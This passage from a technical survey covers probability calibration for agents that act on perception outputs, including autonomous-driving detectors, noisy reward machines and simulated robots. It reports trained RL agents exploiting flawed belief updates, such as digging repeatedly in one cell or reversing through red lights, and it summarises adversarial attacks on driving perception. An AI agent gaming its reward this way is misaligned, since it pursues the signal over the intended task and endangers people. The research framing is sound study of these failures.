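Here $q(s)$ is the stated probability of state $s$ for an image, $a$ is the action that the agent's rule picks from those probabilities, $S$ is the real state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all images. The equation must hold for every loss $L$ in the set and every rule that is best for some loss in the set. An agent whose loss is in the set then knows its average loss in advance and could not lower it by switching to a rule that is best for another loss in the set.

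Suppose a detector outputs 0.002 for half of its images and 0.008 for the other half, while pedestrians appear in 0.5% of both halves. Both outputs are wrong, but the car drives on in either case and their average, 0.005, is correct, so the errors cancel for the car's decision. An agent with a threshold of 0.006, however, would act on the second half when it shouldn't. Decision calibration thus gives up some of the generality that made probabilities attractive, because the designers have to specify which agents will use the probabilities.

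In return, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of classes and actions. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on images of seven skin conditions, where a hospital had to decide whether to treat. Before the correction, the real loss was generally much greater than predicted, and afterwards the two nearly matched. The decisions improved only slightly, so the main benefit was that the hospital could predict its losses more accurately. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient in general, and Zhao and colleagues use an approximation in practice.

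*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) strengthens the guarantee by showing that if an agent knows only that a forecast is decision calibrated for its losses, no other policy has a better worst case than trusting the forecast. With a weaker form of calibration, the agent should hedge by acting as if the truth were the least favourable distribution that the guarantee allows. In tests on two regression datasets, hedging did better than trusting the forecast when the data shifted in a way that preserved the weak guarantee, and performed only slightly worse when nothing shifted. However, a change in the weather may not preserve any guarantee. The result applies to agents that care about average loss, while *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends decision calibration to losses like those of risk-averse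 agents.

*U-calibration* is for a forecaster that doesn't know who will use its forecasts. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster that makes one prediction after another and learns each outcome. It compares each user's total loss with the loss from always predicting the overall frequency of the event. The U-calibration error is essentially the most by which any user with bounded losses does worse than this baseline. Keeping it small is necessary and sufficient for all such users to do well against the baseline, whereas a good Brier score is not sufficient. U-calibration is also easier to achieve than ordinary calibration, because its error over $T$ predictions can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{T}$, which is impossible for the usual calibration error.

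However, U-calibration guarantees only that a car using the detector will decide about as well as it would knowing only how common pedestrians are on average. With more than two outcomes, a forecaster can also be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still have a large U-calibration error.

### Measuring the loss from miscalibration

*Calibration decision loss*, which Hu and Wu introduced in 2024, directly measures the harm from miscalibrated probabilities. It is the most that any agent with payoffs between 0 and 1 loses by taking the probabilities at face value instead of reinterpreting them in the best possible way. Nobody can estimate it reliably from test data. If a detector gives every image a slightly different probability, each probability occurs only once, so the best reinterpretation in hindsight is whatever happened. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*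 (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a perfectly calibrated predictor whose measured loss is at least 1/9 however large the sample.

*Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025) points out that tiny differences in output matter because actions change abruptly at a threshold. Imagine a detector that outputs 0.0101 for half of its images, none of which shows a pedestrian, and 0.0099 for the other half, of which 2% do. Moving every output by 0.0001, to 0.01, would make the detector perfectly calibrated, so a measure that tolerates small changes would rate it as nearly perfect. But the car brakes for the first half and drives on for the second, for an average loss of 1.5. Ignoring the detector and always braking would give an average loss of 1.

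Bairaktari and colleagues propose that the agent round the probabilities before it acts. Rounding would merge the two groups above and bring the loss down to 1. It also puts many images into each group, so engineers can measure the error. The researchers prove that their new measure gives an upper bound on the loss of every agent that rounds in the prescribed way, and that the error in estimating the measure shrinks at nearly the best possible rate as the test set grows.

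The best earlier method rounded probabilities to about $T^{1/3}$ levels for $T$ test images. With a million images, the steps are 0.01 and the estimation error is roughly the same size, ignoring constants. This is precise enough for a decision with a threshold of 0.5, but not for the car, whose threshold is only 0.01.

In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) instead consider only simple reinterpretations of the probabilities, such as those that never reverse their order. Engineers can then estimate the loss from a limited sample. *Isotonic regression*, an old and widely used method, gives the best order-preserving correction, and Gopalan and colleagues prove that it works for all bounded loss functions at once. A similar shortcut may not exist when there are many classes. According to *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*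 (2026), a fast guarantee for agents with any number of actions would imply a breakthrough on a long-standing calibration problem.

### Calibration in fog and in new cities

Every correction is fitted to a set of images, and under *distribution shift* the images in use differ from that set. In 2017 Guo and colleagues showed that modern neural networks were often overconfident and that temperature scaling largely fixed this on familiar data. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), temperature scaling still cuts a standard image classifier's calibration error on familiar data from 4.16% to 1.14%. But in 2019 Ovadia and colleagues found that the benefit often disappears under even a moderate shift.

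The right constant for dividing the raw scores depends on the conditions. Suppose a network's raw scores imply a probability of 0.98, but in clear weather only 88% of such answers are right. Dividing the scores by 2 corrects this. If fog reduces the share of right answers to 60%, the scores need to be divided by about 10, and a car that still divides by 2 will be badly overconfident. The noisy traffic-light photographs in the PBP experiments caused this kind of failure.

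Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, measured the problem in two driving detectors, one using cameras and the other a laser scanner. They fitted each correction to ordinary nuScenes images, then tested it on ordinary data and on data with ten kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between a detection's confidence and the share of detections at that confidence that were real objects.

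| Correction | Camera, ordinary | Camera, corrupted | Laser, ordinary | Laser, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| One temperature per class | 5.3 | 10.3 | 7.8 | 13.4 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Isotonic regression per class, adjusted for familiarity | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Under corruption, isotonic regression for each class still removed over 40% of the camera detector's error and about two thirds of the laser detector's, but the errors that remained were two and a half to four times as large as on ordinary data. A single temperature on the camera detector did little better than no correction. Beemelmanns and colleagues write that the standard corrections in general do little better than none under corruption, but that doesn't fit the results for isotonic regression.

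The last row shows their own method, which measures how closely the detector's internal features for an object resemble those of objects in the training data and adjusts the correction accordingly. The gain was small under corruption but larger when they trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore. In Singapore, the error was 10.1 without correction, 5.1 with isotonic regression and 3.6 with their method.

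These figures provide little evidence about a threshold of 0.01, because the benchmark discards detections with a confidence below 0.05 and so omits the range in which the car has to choose between driving on and braking. It also cannot count an object for which the detector produced no box. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) adds that ordinary detectors give no probability that a stretch of road is empty, so there is no such probability to recalibrate. Combining probabilities for single pixels doesn't produce a reliable one. If each of 1,000 pixels has a 99.9% chance of being empty, a program that treats them as independent calculates only a 37% chance that the whole region is empty. A correction fitted to regions of one size nearly removed the error at that size, but at other sizes the results were about as bad as with no correction.

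*Ensembles* are the other common remedy. Engineers train several networks separately and average their outputs, hoping that the outputs will differ on unfamiliar images and so lower the average confidence. Beemelmanns and colleagues' ensembles of six detectors were less accurate than one uncorrected detector and slightly worse calibrated, even on ordinary data (9.1 against 8.6 for cameras). The program that matched boxes from different networks tended to merge neighbouring small objects, such as traffic cones, so the fault may be in the matching rather than in ensembles themselves.

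Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested both remedies on satellite images, where matching isn't a problem. They compared 16 pretrained networks under simulated cloud and other degradation, and neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the loss of calibration. They never retrained the main network, though, so the members of each ensemble shared the same features and were less likely to disagree than fully separate networks. A third method, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images.

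Calibration on clear images did not predict calibration under cloud. On two datasets where every network received the same colour images, networks pretrained on satellite data and those pretrained on everyday photographs had almost the same calibration error in clear conditions (0.023 and 0.024). Under the heaviest cloud, the error rose to 0.44 for the satellite networks and 0.25 for the photograph networks. The satellite networks' features changed less than the photograph networks' when cloud was added but lost just as much useful information, so the satellite networks stayed confident.

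This also weakens a popular safeguard, letting the system abstain when its confidence is low. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, but the networks' confidence stayed so high that they abstained on almost no images. A planner that ignores images with high reported uncertainty would have accepted nearly all of them.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work by Wiles and colleagues in which larger models and more pretraining data tended to improve calibration on unfamiliar data. Tu, Deng and colleagues found in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models* (2024) that a temperature fitted on one dataset improved calibration on others, even when the categories changed. They studied models that classify an image by comparing it with short descriptions, so the result may not apply to models that write out an answer and a confidence.

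### One probability problem in several wordings

When the downstream agent gets its probabilities from a language-based model, the wording of the question is another source of error. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, September 2026) introduced a test called Sys1Cal-v1, which has 92 problems with known exact probabilities, written out in 365 versions. One problem describes 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, and asks whether an object drawn at random is of the first kind. Other versions give 80,000 and 20,000 objects, or a table with 40 and 10, but the answer is always 0.8.

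Porcedda tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that returns probabilities instead of text, and SemIf, an open-source alternative. Jev accepts three kinds of question: a yes-or-no judgment, a choice between options, and a rating on a scale. Each figure below averages ten answers to every version.

| Model and kind of question | Average error | Average difference between equivalent versions |
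|---|---|---|
| Jev, yes or no | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Jev, scale | 0.114 | 0.066 |
| Jev, choice | 0.236 | 0.100 |
| SemIf, choice | 0.371 | 0.117 |

The smallest average error, 0.082, is eight times the car's braking threshold. Changing only the version shifted the answer by an average of more than four times that threshold. These text problems contained all the necessary information, so the errors came from reading and calculating rather than from poor images.

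The kind of question mattered even more than the version. Porcedda suggests that Jev assigns some probability to "uncertain" and then leaves it out when choosing between "true" and "false". Correcting the choice answers with a formula based on this idea cut their average error from 0.236 to 0.120. He fitted the formula on the same problems, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, and he stresses that the results do not prove that the model works this way.

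In his example, an agent loses 100 for acting on a wrong belief and 45 for passing the case to a person. Jev's choice answer gives "true" a probability of 0.632, so acting as if the statement were true looks best, with an expected loss of 36.8. The corrected probability is 0.4, which raises that expected loss to 60, while acting as if the statement were false has an expected loss of 40. If the correction is right, trusting the original number adds 20 to the expected loss. The general limit on the added loss from an error of 0.232 is 46.4.

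Answers can also depend on how the options are labelled. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent comparison in which swapping which description was labelled "yes" and which "no" changed about half of Jev's answers. The paper's own network is designed so that the order of the options cannot affect the probabilities, but it can still give different answers to two wordings of the same question.

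### Deliberate attacks

An attack differs from fog because the attacker looks for the inputs on which the network does worst. The attacker may alter a digital image slightly, or put a printed pattern on a sign or on the road. Calibration doesn't protect against these attacks, because it describes averages over ordinary images, and attacked images come from a different distribution.

The most familiar attacks produce a wrong label, often with high confidence. Other attacks change only the confidence. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) altered images so that networks became more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, while their accuracy stayed the same. In the night scene, such an attack might change "signpost 0.7, pedestrian 0.2" to "signpost 0.99, pedestrian 0.005". The car would then drive on instead of braking,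 and a monitor that checks for label changes would not detect the attack, because the label is still "signpost".

A planner that received just the label would also have driven on, so the attack only removes the advantage of having the probability. The harm can be greater when the planner multiplies the odds from several images, because one attacked image can outweigh several unaltered ones.

The planner's threshold affects how hard an attack is. Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.95. To hide the pedestrian, an attacker must push the probability below 0.5 if the car brakes at 0.5, or below 0.01 if it brakes at 0.01. In *log-odds* (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$), which is roughly the scale of the network's raw scores, pushing it below 0.01 takes about two and a half times as large a change. But the lower threshold also makes false braking easier to cause, because raising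 the probability for an empty road from 0.0001 to 0.01 takes half the change in log-odds that raising it to 0.5 would. A detector that outputs only a label, with its threshold at 0.01, has the same strengths and weaknesses.

Probabilities also help an attacker searching for a weakness by trial and error. They show whether each small change to the input brings the attack closer to success, while a label shows only whether it has succeeded. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, made a classifier mistake images for a category of their choice. This took a median of about 11,550 queries per image with the class probabilities and about 2.7 million with only the top label. Later methods need far fewer queries in both cases.

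Hiding the probabilities therefore only delays attackers. It also matters less for a car than for an online service, since a passer-by can't read the detector's output whether or not it includes probabilities. A determined attacker could buy the same model of car and examine its software, or develop an attack on a similar network and hope that it transfers.

An attacker who can read the learned features may have hundreds of numbers to manipulate instead of three probabilities, and can try to make one object's features match another's. A planner that acts directly on features may also respond to changes that don't affect any label or probability, so engineers who monitor only labels and probabilities would miss them.

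The coverage guarantee for prediction sets assumes that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, and an attacked image is not. An attacker can try to get a pedestrian left out of the set, or can make the set so large that the planner finds no safe action and the car stops. Some methods keep the guarantee for image changes up to a fixed size, but they do so by making the sets larger.

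### From a fooled detector to a vehicle that crashes

Fooling a detector in a single image may have no effect on the vehicle, because later components smooth over brief errors. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2020) found that an attack on the detector needed a success rate of over 98% to affect the tracker that follows objects from image to image, which no attack at the time achieved. They then designed an attack on how the tracker matches detections to objects. It succeeded almost every time with an average of three attacked images, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

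In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested well-known attacks on a whole driving system in simulation. The attacks hide stop signs from detectors, but none made the simulated car break traffic rules. Their designers had not allowed for how large the sign appears at each distance or for how the car moves and brakes. When Wang, Luo and colleagues accounted for both, the rate of violations rose by about 70%.

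An attack on lane keeping had much more direct effects. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2021), Sato, Shen and colleagues designed patches that look like dirt on the road and mislead the lane detector of a production driver-assistance system. Their method accounted for how each steering error would change the next image. In 80 scenarios based on real drives, the attack succeeded more than 97% of the time and took less than a second on average, faster than most drivers react. In the scenarios they simulated, the car crashed every time, even with automatic emergency braking.

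A high success rate against a detector is thus poor evidence that an attack endangers the vehicle, because the danger depends on whether the attacker has planned for the tracker, the controller and the vehicle's movement. For the same reason, the failure of a simple attack is poor evidence that the vehicle is safe.

### When a label beats an overconfident probability

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a detector outputs "signpost" for two kinds of image, one with a true pedestrian probability of 0.002 and the other with 0.08. Suppose also that in fog the detector's probabilities are ten times too small, so the planner receives 0.0002 and 0.008. Both are below the threshold, so the car always drives on. The table compares the average losses for two mixtures of these images.

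| What the planner receives | 10% of images have probability 0.08 | 20% of images have probability 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Label with a known error rate | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Probability ten times too small | 0.98 | 1.76 |

In the left-hand column, 0.98% of the objects labeled "signpost" are pedestrians. A planner given the label and this error rate drives on, as does a planner using the overconfident probabilities, so the two do equally well. In the right-hand column, the error rate is 1.76%. The planner using the label now brakes every time and loses 1, while the planner using the probabilities drives on and loses 1.76 on average.

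An overconfident probability is therefore worse than a label when it leads the planner to the wrong decision and comparing the label's error rate with the planner's threshold would have led to the right one. This assumes engineers know the label's error rate in fog. If they measured it only in clear weather, where it might be 0.5%, the planner with the label would also drive on.

Engineers with enough labelled images from fog could also use them to correct the probabilities, which would then be at least as good as the label. But the label needs less data. Measuring an error rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 images, and checking ten ranges of probability to the same standard takes about ten times as many. A label with one measured error rate may therefore be safer when engineers have only a thousand or so images from fog, or when they use a purchased detector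 whose scores change at every software update. The label loses this advantage under a deliberate attack, because the attacker can change how often it is wrong.

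## What happens when the same perception error repeats

A detector can give the right probability for every image and still leave an agent with a badly wrong belief, if the agent treats each image as fresh evidence. Suppose a parked car's camera looks at a dark shape, and the detector gives a pedestrian probability of 0.6. Of all views like this one, 60% do show a pedestrian, so the detector is calibrated. Nothing moves, the next nine images are almost identical, and the detector outputs 0.6 each time. Starting from even odds, an agent that assumes the ten outputs are independent multiplies the odds of 1.5 ten times:

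$$1.5^{10} \approx 57.7, \qquad \frac{57.7}{58.7} \approx 0.98$$

The correct probability of a pedestrian is still 0.6, because the last nine images contained nothing new. Over 100 such scenes, the agent would be 98% sure of a pedestrian every time and wrong in about 40.

The same mistake can keep the car from braking for a pedestrian. If the detector outputs 0.4 for each image, the combined probability falls below the car's braking threshold of 0.01 after 12 images, which takes less than half a second at 30 images per second. The car then drives on with an expected loss of 40. Multiplying the odds worked in the earlier three-look example only because those looks were independent. Calibration measures don't detect the problem because they check each output separately, and every output here is correct.

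### Reward machines with noisy labels

Repeated errors also matter when an agent has to remember whether something has happened. A *reward machine* is an automaton that tracks progress on a task and determines the reward. For a robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot, the machine starts in the state "no gold yet". It moves to "has gold" when the robot digs up gold, and the robot earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the depot while the machine is in that state.

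Designers usually assume that the agent knows for certain when each event occurs. Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, drop this assumption. If the robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, it doesn't know which state the machine is in. The task becomes a POMDP, even if the robot always knows its own position. They compare four ways to handle this:

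- *Thresholding* treats an event as having happened if its probability is at least 0.5, and keeps a single guess of the task state.
- *Independent belief updating* keeps a probability for every task state and treats the labels at each step as independent of all earlier ones.
- A *recurrent policy* ignores the machine and learns to act from the whole history, using a neural network with memory.
- *Direct modelling* trains a recurrent network to predict the task state from the history, then gives the predicted probabilities to the policy.

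Let $b_t(u)$ be the agent's belief that the machine is in state $u$, and let $\delta(u',\sigma)$ be the state that follows $u'$ when the events $\sigma$ occur. Independent belief updating computes

$$b_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{u',\sigma} b_t(u')\,\Pr(\sigma)\,\mathbf{1}[\delta(u',\sigma)=u]$$

where the last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

*Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024), the later version of the study, shows what this formula does when the robot digs repeatedly in a cell that has a 0.3 chance of containing gold. The belief that the robot has gold is $1-0.7^k$ after $k$ digs, so it rises from 0.3 after one dig to 0.51 after two and 0.97 after ten. But either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does, so the belief should stay at 0.3. The formula would be right if the robot dug in $k$ different cells with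 independent contents.

Robots trained with independent updating learned to exploit the error by digging repeatedly in one cell. Robots trained with thresholding often dug once in a nearby cell that had a stated 0.6 probability of gold but held pyrite, then went straight to the depot.

### Waiting outside the kitchen

In another task, a household robot must make sure three chores are done before it leaves the house. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can't see which ones are until it enters the kitchen. Until then, the best possible label for "the dishes are washed" is a probability of 1/3 at every step.

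Independent updating treats each step as a new chance that the dishes are washed, so after $t$ steps it gives a probability of $1-(2/3)^t$ that they have been washed. If the three chores are independent, the beliefs change as follows.

| Steps spent waiting | One chore done | All three done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Correct answer at every step | 0.33 | 0.04 |

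Dirty dishes stay dirty until somebody washes them, so waiting changes nothing. Robots trained with this method often stayed in the hallway and never entered the kitchen.

An agent that instead multiplied in odds of 1 to 2 at every step would make the opposite mistake and become nearly certain that the dishes were dirty. This is the same way that an agent that left the prior in became nearly certain that the road was empty after three blank images.

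### Driving through the light in reverse

Thresholding fails differently. In the traffic-light task, a vehicle must drive through an intersection, collect a package and drive back. Its only camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light when it crosses in reverse.

Suppose the light is red 40% of the time. After the vehicle crosses in reverse, the probability that it ran a red light should be 0.4. Thresholding rounds this to "no violation", so reversing appears safe, and it avoids the wait for green. The penalty for running a red light comes later, and by then nothing in the vehicle's record of the task links the penalty to the crossing. Vehicles trained this way often reversed through red lights.

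Rounding hides more of the risk with every crossing. If the crossings were independent, the chance of having run at least one red light after ten crossings in reverse would be over 99%, but the record would still show no violation. Independent updating handles this case well because the light has time to change between crossings, so they are nearly independent.

### Results for the four methods

The next table combines the results of both versions of the study.

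| Method | Gold mining | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholding | Fails if it misjudges any cell | Fails | Makes progress |
| Independent belief updating | Poor | Makes progress | Fails |
| Recurrent policy | Little progress | Poor | Poor |
| Direct modelling | Close to an agent that knows the true task state | Same | Same |

In gold mining, a simple rule replaced the learned network and updated the belief only on the first dig in each cell. The 2024 version added a simulated robot car that had to touch a pillar of a named colour, chosen from 18 colours. Direct modelling again performed nearly as well as the agent with the true task state.

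In the traffic-light and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues kept training the label predictors on data from the agents' own behaviour, so the failures did not come from too little training data. They also prove that when the agent can't see the whole state of the world, thresholding and independent updating can produce the wrong belief even with an ideal label predictor. Direct modelling can produce the correct belief because it learns how events at different times are linked. The recurrent policy could in principle learn the same links, but it had to discover them and the structure of the task from rewards alone.

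### Learning the task from noisy sensors

In those experiments, the designers supplied the reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that learns the machine as well. Prob-IRM uses the sensors' probabilities to sample sequences of events that might have occurred. It then searches for a simple machine that explains most of them, giving more weight to sequences it sampled often. The agent tracks its progress with independent belief updating.

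In grid-world office tasks, such as collecting coffee and delivering it, Prob-IRM usually did about as well as an agent with a hand-written reward machine. A recurrent policy never solved these tasks reliably. An earlier method that learns reward machines without allowing for noise did well with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones. With sensors set to 80% confidence, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three locations in order, but it did worse with four and much worse with five.

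Parac and colleagues also tested thresholding at 80% confidence. A threshold of 0.7 worked well, but one of 0.9 rejected every event and made learning impossible.

One paper acknowledges that its belief update counts repeated readings as new evidence. In its example, the sensor is right 99% of the time and 2 of the 108 cells contain a coffee machine, so after one detection the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine is 0.65. The robot then pushes against a wall and stays where it is. Two more identical readings raise its belief that it has coffee to 0.88 and then 0.96.

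The update to 0.96 is wrong whether or not the sensor's errors are independent, because it treats three measurements of one fact as three separate chances to collect coffee. If the same fault causes all three readings, the belief should stay at 0.65. If the errors are independent at each step, three detections in a row justify a belief above 0.999.

Parac and colleagues report "minimal practical impact" from this problem, but one of their tests suggests it can matter. When they made the sensors for coffee, the office and the obstacles all noisy, the agent with the correct hand-written machine did worse than the agent with a learned one. At each step, the hand-written machine added a small probability that the task was already complete, and the total could grow large enough to end the episode early. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly. This looks like the same double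 counting, at least where the robot revisited cells.

### Combining views of a room

A robot searching a home for an object sees the same furniture many times and has to decide when it has found its target. *Perception Matters* (Prasanna, Honerkamp and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to combine these views in simulated homes. A network assigned class probabilities to every pixel, and the robot projected them onto a map with cells 3 centimetres wide. Temperature scaling cut the network's expected calibration error from 26% to 5%.

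Their method averages all the probabilities for a cell, giving more weight to views with low entropy. The robot reports finding the object only if it is within a metre and the entropy of the cell's average is below 40% of the maximum. In the first test, every version followed the same route, so all of them received the same images.

| How the robot combined views | Success | False finds | Missed |
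|---|---|---|---|
| Latest view only | 30.1% | 67.0% | 3.0% |
| Latest view, ignoring uncertain detections | 71.7% | 7.9% | 20.4% |
| Multiplying the evidence | 70.3% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| Plain average | 73.8% | 8.5% | 17.7% |
| Weighted average | 74.9% | 8.7% | 16.4% |
| True labels | 99.2% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

Averaging produced fewer than half as many false finds as multiplying. Repeated errors probably explain much of the difference, since averaging ten outputs of 0.6 gives 0.6, while the multiplying method gives 0.98. But averaging also missed more objects, because it can't combine several weak, independent views into strong evidence. The pattern was similar when a learned agent chose its own route. Multiplying gave a success rate of 52.9% with 27.1% false finds, and weighted averaging gave 56.4% with 15.6%.

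In the second row of the table, ignoring uncertain detections brought most of the improvement even though the robot still used only its latest view of each cell. This weakens Prasanna and colleagues' conclusion that combining views over time is essential. Calibration also mattered a great deal. With uncalibrated probabilities, the robot succeeded in only 47.9% of searches when it used the plain average.

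The weighting also makes overconfident mistakes more harmful. With two classes, a view that gives a probability of 0.99 has about one twelfth the entropy of one that gives 0.6, so it counts about twelve times as much.

### Imitating errors that last

Engineers need a closed-loop test that reproduces lasting errors to see how a planner handles them. A *perception error model* takes the true positions of objects in a simulator and returns what a flawed detector might output. It replaces the sensors and the detector, so engineers can run many tests without generating realistic camera images.

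*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) describes a model in which a vehicle ahead switches between being detected and being missed. One setting controls how often the detector misses the vehicle overall, and another controls how long each miss lasts.

Suppose two detectors process ten images per second and each misses a vehicle in 25% of them. They get the same score if each image is scored separately. If the first detector's misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten given images in a row is $0.25^{10}$, or about one in a million. The second detector's misses come in runs that last two seconds on average, so after one miss it misses the next image with a probability of 0.95. Its chance of missing the same ten images is $0.25 \times 0.95^9$, or about 16%.

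Piazzoni and colleagues connected their model to Apollo, an open-source driving system, and had the simulated car follow another vehicle to a red light. Detecting the vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection mattered much more, and the car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short. *PEM* (2023) also contrasts frequent short gaps with rarer long ones, and argues that no single perception score can suit every planner because perception requirements vary with driving style.

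Brief errors can still be harmful. In another test, the model detected a pedestrian crossing the road in every image but sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this error approached 50% per image, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake, much as in the Tempe crash. The vehicle in the first test was already in the car's path, so its presence alone was enough reason to slow down, whereas Apollo needed several images to predict the pedestrian's path.

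Hand-made error models may leave out mistakes that real detectors make. *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network to imitate a given detector's errors, including false detections and mistakes that affect a group of objects together. In tests with three camera-based detectors on the nuScenes dataset, the gap between the imitation's precision and the real detector's was 15–32% smaller than with the best earlier type of model.

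They then searched for errors that would make a simple learned planner choose a path that led to a collision within three seconds. The network draws its errors from bell curves, and the search could move each underlying value by up to one, two or three standard deviations. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision.

| Input to the planner | DETR3D | BEVFormer | StreamPETR |
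|---|---|---|---|
| Real detector output | 3.40% | 3.20% | 3.40% |
| Typical imitated errors | 3.56% | 3.36% | 3.58% |
| Worst found within 1 standard deviation | 4.27% | 4.47% | 4.77% |
| Worst found within 3 standard deviations | 5.88% | 6.20% | 6.28% |

For BEVFormer, the worst errors raised the collision rate by 85% compared with typical imitated errors. The harmful errors were generally no larger than those of a real detector, so the planner was more vulnerable to their pattern than to their size. The figures don't measure how often such failures would occur, because the search picked the most harmful pattern for each scene, and many values that are plausible individually can be very unlikely in combination.

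EMPERROR models how errors on different objects are related at one moment, but not how errors persist over time, and its test was open-loop. The test therefore can't show what happens when the same mistake lasts for two seconds while the car keeps moving. Piazzoni and colleagues' simpler model suits that question better, although its errors are less realistic.

### What each remedy costs

Tracking the task state directly worked best in Li and colleagues' experiments, but it needs training data that record the true task state at every step. They collected 2,000 training episodes for each of the three larger tasks, which came to between 103,000 and 3.7 million interactions. Parac and colleagues point out that such labels may not exist where every sensor is noisy. Events that are rare in the training data are also hard to learn, and these may be the dangerous ones.

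A red-light detector can serve many tasks, but a network trained to track one task can't simply be reused for another. In the traffic-light task, GPT-4o needed no extra training to produce labels nearly as good as those of a purpose-trained network.

Discounting repeated views keeps the detector general. Suppose the evidence in each of $n$ views has Gaussian noise, and the noise in any two views has correlation $\rho$. Starting from even odds, the combined log-odds are

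$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}\;\bar{\ell}$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-odds of the separate views. For ten views that each give 0.6:

| Correlation between views | Equivalent number of independent views | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes nearly half the value of the ten views. Engineers have to estimate the correlation, which changes with the situation because successive images from a parked car are more alike than those from a moving one. If their estimate is too high, the agent discards real evidence and may keep braking for an empty road. Counting each place only once avoids this estimate, but it works only where the agent can recognise an exact repeat, and two camera images are never quite identical.

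The agent can also move to get a different view. The household robot can resolve its uncertainty by entering the kitchen, and the gold-mining robot can dig in several cells instead of one. Moving takes time, and in the 2022 gold-mining task each move carried a penalty of 0.05, compared with a reward of 1 for delivering gold.

A POMDP planner can weigh the drawbacks of moving against the value of a better view, but only if its model accounts for the correlation between repeated errors. If the model assumes that errors are independent, ten more images from the same spot appear to settle the question, so the planner has little reason to move. Even a new angle may not help if the cause of the error moves with the object, as a bulky costume does. A different kind of sensor, such as radar, is then more likely to provide new evidence.

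## Does the decision-maker use the uncertainty it is given?

An agent can receive a correct probability and still treat it as a label, for example by applying a fixed threshold of 0.5. The benefit of a richer output therefore depends on how the agent uses it to choose an action.

### Three ways to act on one belief

*Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) isolates this step in a simulation of foraging animals. Each run starts with 50 agents, 150 food items and 20 stationary predators. Agents use up energy over time and gain it by eating. They die if they run out of energy or touch a predator.

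For the nearest object, the agent receives a label, "food" or "predator", which is wrong with a probability that varies between runs. It also receives a noisy measurement that tends to be higher for food. It combines the two using Bayes' rule into a single belief, then follows one of three policies:

- The *blind* policy approaches the object if food is the likelier class and otherwise moves away.
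- The *skeptical* policy does the same only if the likelier class has a probability above 0.65. Otherwise it abstains and takes a random step.
- The *verify* policy spends energy on a second look when neither class exceeds 0.65, then follows the skeptical rule.

The paper describes the blind policy as acting directly on the label, but the policy's formula uses the belief, so all three policies start from the same information.

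When at most 10% of labels were wrong, agents survived for about 700 of the 750 steps under every policy. With the blind policy, average survival fell to about 650 steps when 20% of labels were wrong and to 200 when 50% were wrong. At 50%, the label is no better than chance and only the measurement helps. Survival fell more gradually with the other two policies and was longest with the verify policy.

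The blind policy's threshold of 0.5 is right only if dying is as bad as losing one meal, and a threshold of 0.65 is right only if dying is less than twice as bad as that. If dying is as bad as losing nine meals, the threshold should be 0.9.

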